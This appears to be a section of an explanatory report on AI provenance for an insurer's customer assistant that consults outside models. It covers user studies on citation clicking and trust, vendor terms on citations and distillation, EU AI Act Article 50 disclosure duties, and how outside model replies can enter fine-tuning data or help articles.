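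A page can exist and support a claim but still be a poor source. The same survey reports that a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, some answers cite unsourced text written by another model. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found a different problem with the choice of sources.

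### Whether readers use source labels

Few readers check the sources they are given. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which participants paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but even those had a hover rate of only about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. User satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

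Better design changes what people do with sources, though perhaps not how much they rely on them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) tested five ways of displaying sources with 394 participants. They averaged 0.85 clicks when they had to expand a list of sources and 0.32 when hovering over a citation showed a preview, and most clicked on nothing. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays using an AI system that displayed its sources in different ways. The display affected how often they opened citations, but the essays averaged about 5.4 to 5.5 citations with every display.

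In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. An insurer that cites an ombudsman's decision in a wrong answer could therefore make the customer more confident in it.

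Even readers who do check may not get an independent view. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. When participants checked facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. The researchers also argue that it becomes harder to tell where a model came from as companies build models into other products. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common these habits are, but the findings are consistent with the clicking studies.

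People seem to notice a plain label about who wrote a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which asked participants to judge the reasoning in online comments, 82.2% correctly identified the label they had seen. But the labels also biased participants, who rated comments labelled "AI" lower than those labelled "Human+AI". A label can therefore change a reader's opinion of a text without helping her find a mistake in it.

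The insurer should therefore state important doubts in the answer itself. A customer who never opens a source can still use a sentence like "Your policy covers the floor if the hose burst suddenly, but not if it had been leaking slowly." A small icon with the outside vendor's name would not have prompted her to mention the dripping.

### Vendors' terms on citations and training

Some contracts require a company to display citations and other material that a paraphrase would drop. In 2025, OpenAI's developer documentation required companies that showed users information from its web search to make the citations visible and clickable. Google's terms for answers based on its search required companies to display the search suggestions that came with the answer. Such rules can conflict with the advice to turn links into plain text for safety. The insurer can satisfy both by checking each address,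 building the clickable link itself, and leaving out the claim along with its citation if the address fails the check.

Other terms restrict what a company does with the text afterwards. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing models. It is debatable whether an insurer's in-house claims assistant competes with a general-purpose model, but a company that sells its own assistant is more likely to breach these terms. DeepSeek, by contrast, released its R1 model in 2025 under a licence that expressly allowed distillation. Because terms differ between vendors, the insurer needs to know the provider, model and date behind each passage to work out which terms apply.

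### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

An insurer with customers in the European Union also has transparency duties under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a July amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 but left these duties in place.

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. For the combined answer, the provider is the insurer, even though another vendor's model wrote part of it. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* points out that many companies that build on someone else's model take on this responsibility without noticing.

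The insurer must design its assistant so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives systems already on the market by 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. That grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

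The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. One notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission lists insurance as an area where periodic reminders are likely to be necessary. A generic reference to an "assistant" does not count as a notice.

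Several points in the guidelines bear directly on outside models:

- Text that passes only between machines needs no mark, so an outside reply may reach the insurer unmarked.
- The insurer may rely on a mark that the outside model's vendor adds, but it remains responsible for showing that its own system complies.
- An AI agent should disclose itself to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output.
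- Companies do not have to keep a full provenance chain.

The third point comes closest to a duty to disclose a consultation, but it concerns the agent identifying itself as AI and does not mention naming the other system. An insurer could comply with Article 50 without telling its customer that a second company's model was involved. Data protection law separately requires companies to tell people who receives their personal data, and the Commission notes that Article 50 does not affect those duties.

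### How outside text enters a company's training data

A company can train its own model on another vendor's output without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose the insurer logs its assistant's conversations, selects the answers that customers rated as helpful, and trains its own model further on them (fine-tuning). The log records each combined answer as the assistant's words, so the outside model's conclusions become examples of how the insurer's model should answer.

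Selection can raise the outside share. If a share *s* of all answers used an outside reply, and customers were *r* times as likely to rate those answers as helpful, then

outside share of the training data = *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

If a fifth of answers used an outside model and those answers were twice as likely to get a good rating, they would make up a third of the training data. Even with a small consultation budget, the insurer might train its model on difficult questions largely from those consultations.

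Training the insurer's model on logged replies may break the vendor's terms and can also weaken the insurer's checks. If the outside model regularly labels slow leaks as sudden, the insurer's model may learn to do the same, and would then be less likely to catch that mistake in later replies. The customer's facts enter the training data with the answer, and deleting the log later doesn't remove what the model has learned from it.

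An outside model's reply can also reach the assistant's later answers without training. An employee might turn a good reply about burst hoses into a help article, which the assistant later retrieves and cites as the insurer's own guidance. A reader who followed the citation would find a real page on the insurer's website that agreed with the answer, although both came from the same outside reply.

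A search for the outside model's exact wording would miss most paraphrases, so the insurer has to attach the provenance record when it first saves the answer. It can then exclude answers that draw on the outside model from training, or replace them with answers its own staff have written from the policy. For old logs without these records, the safest choice is to leave out every conversation in which the assistant could have called an outside model.
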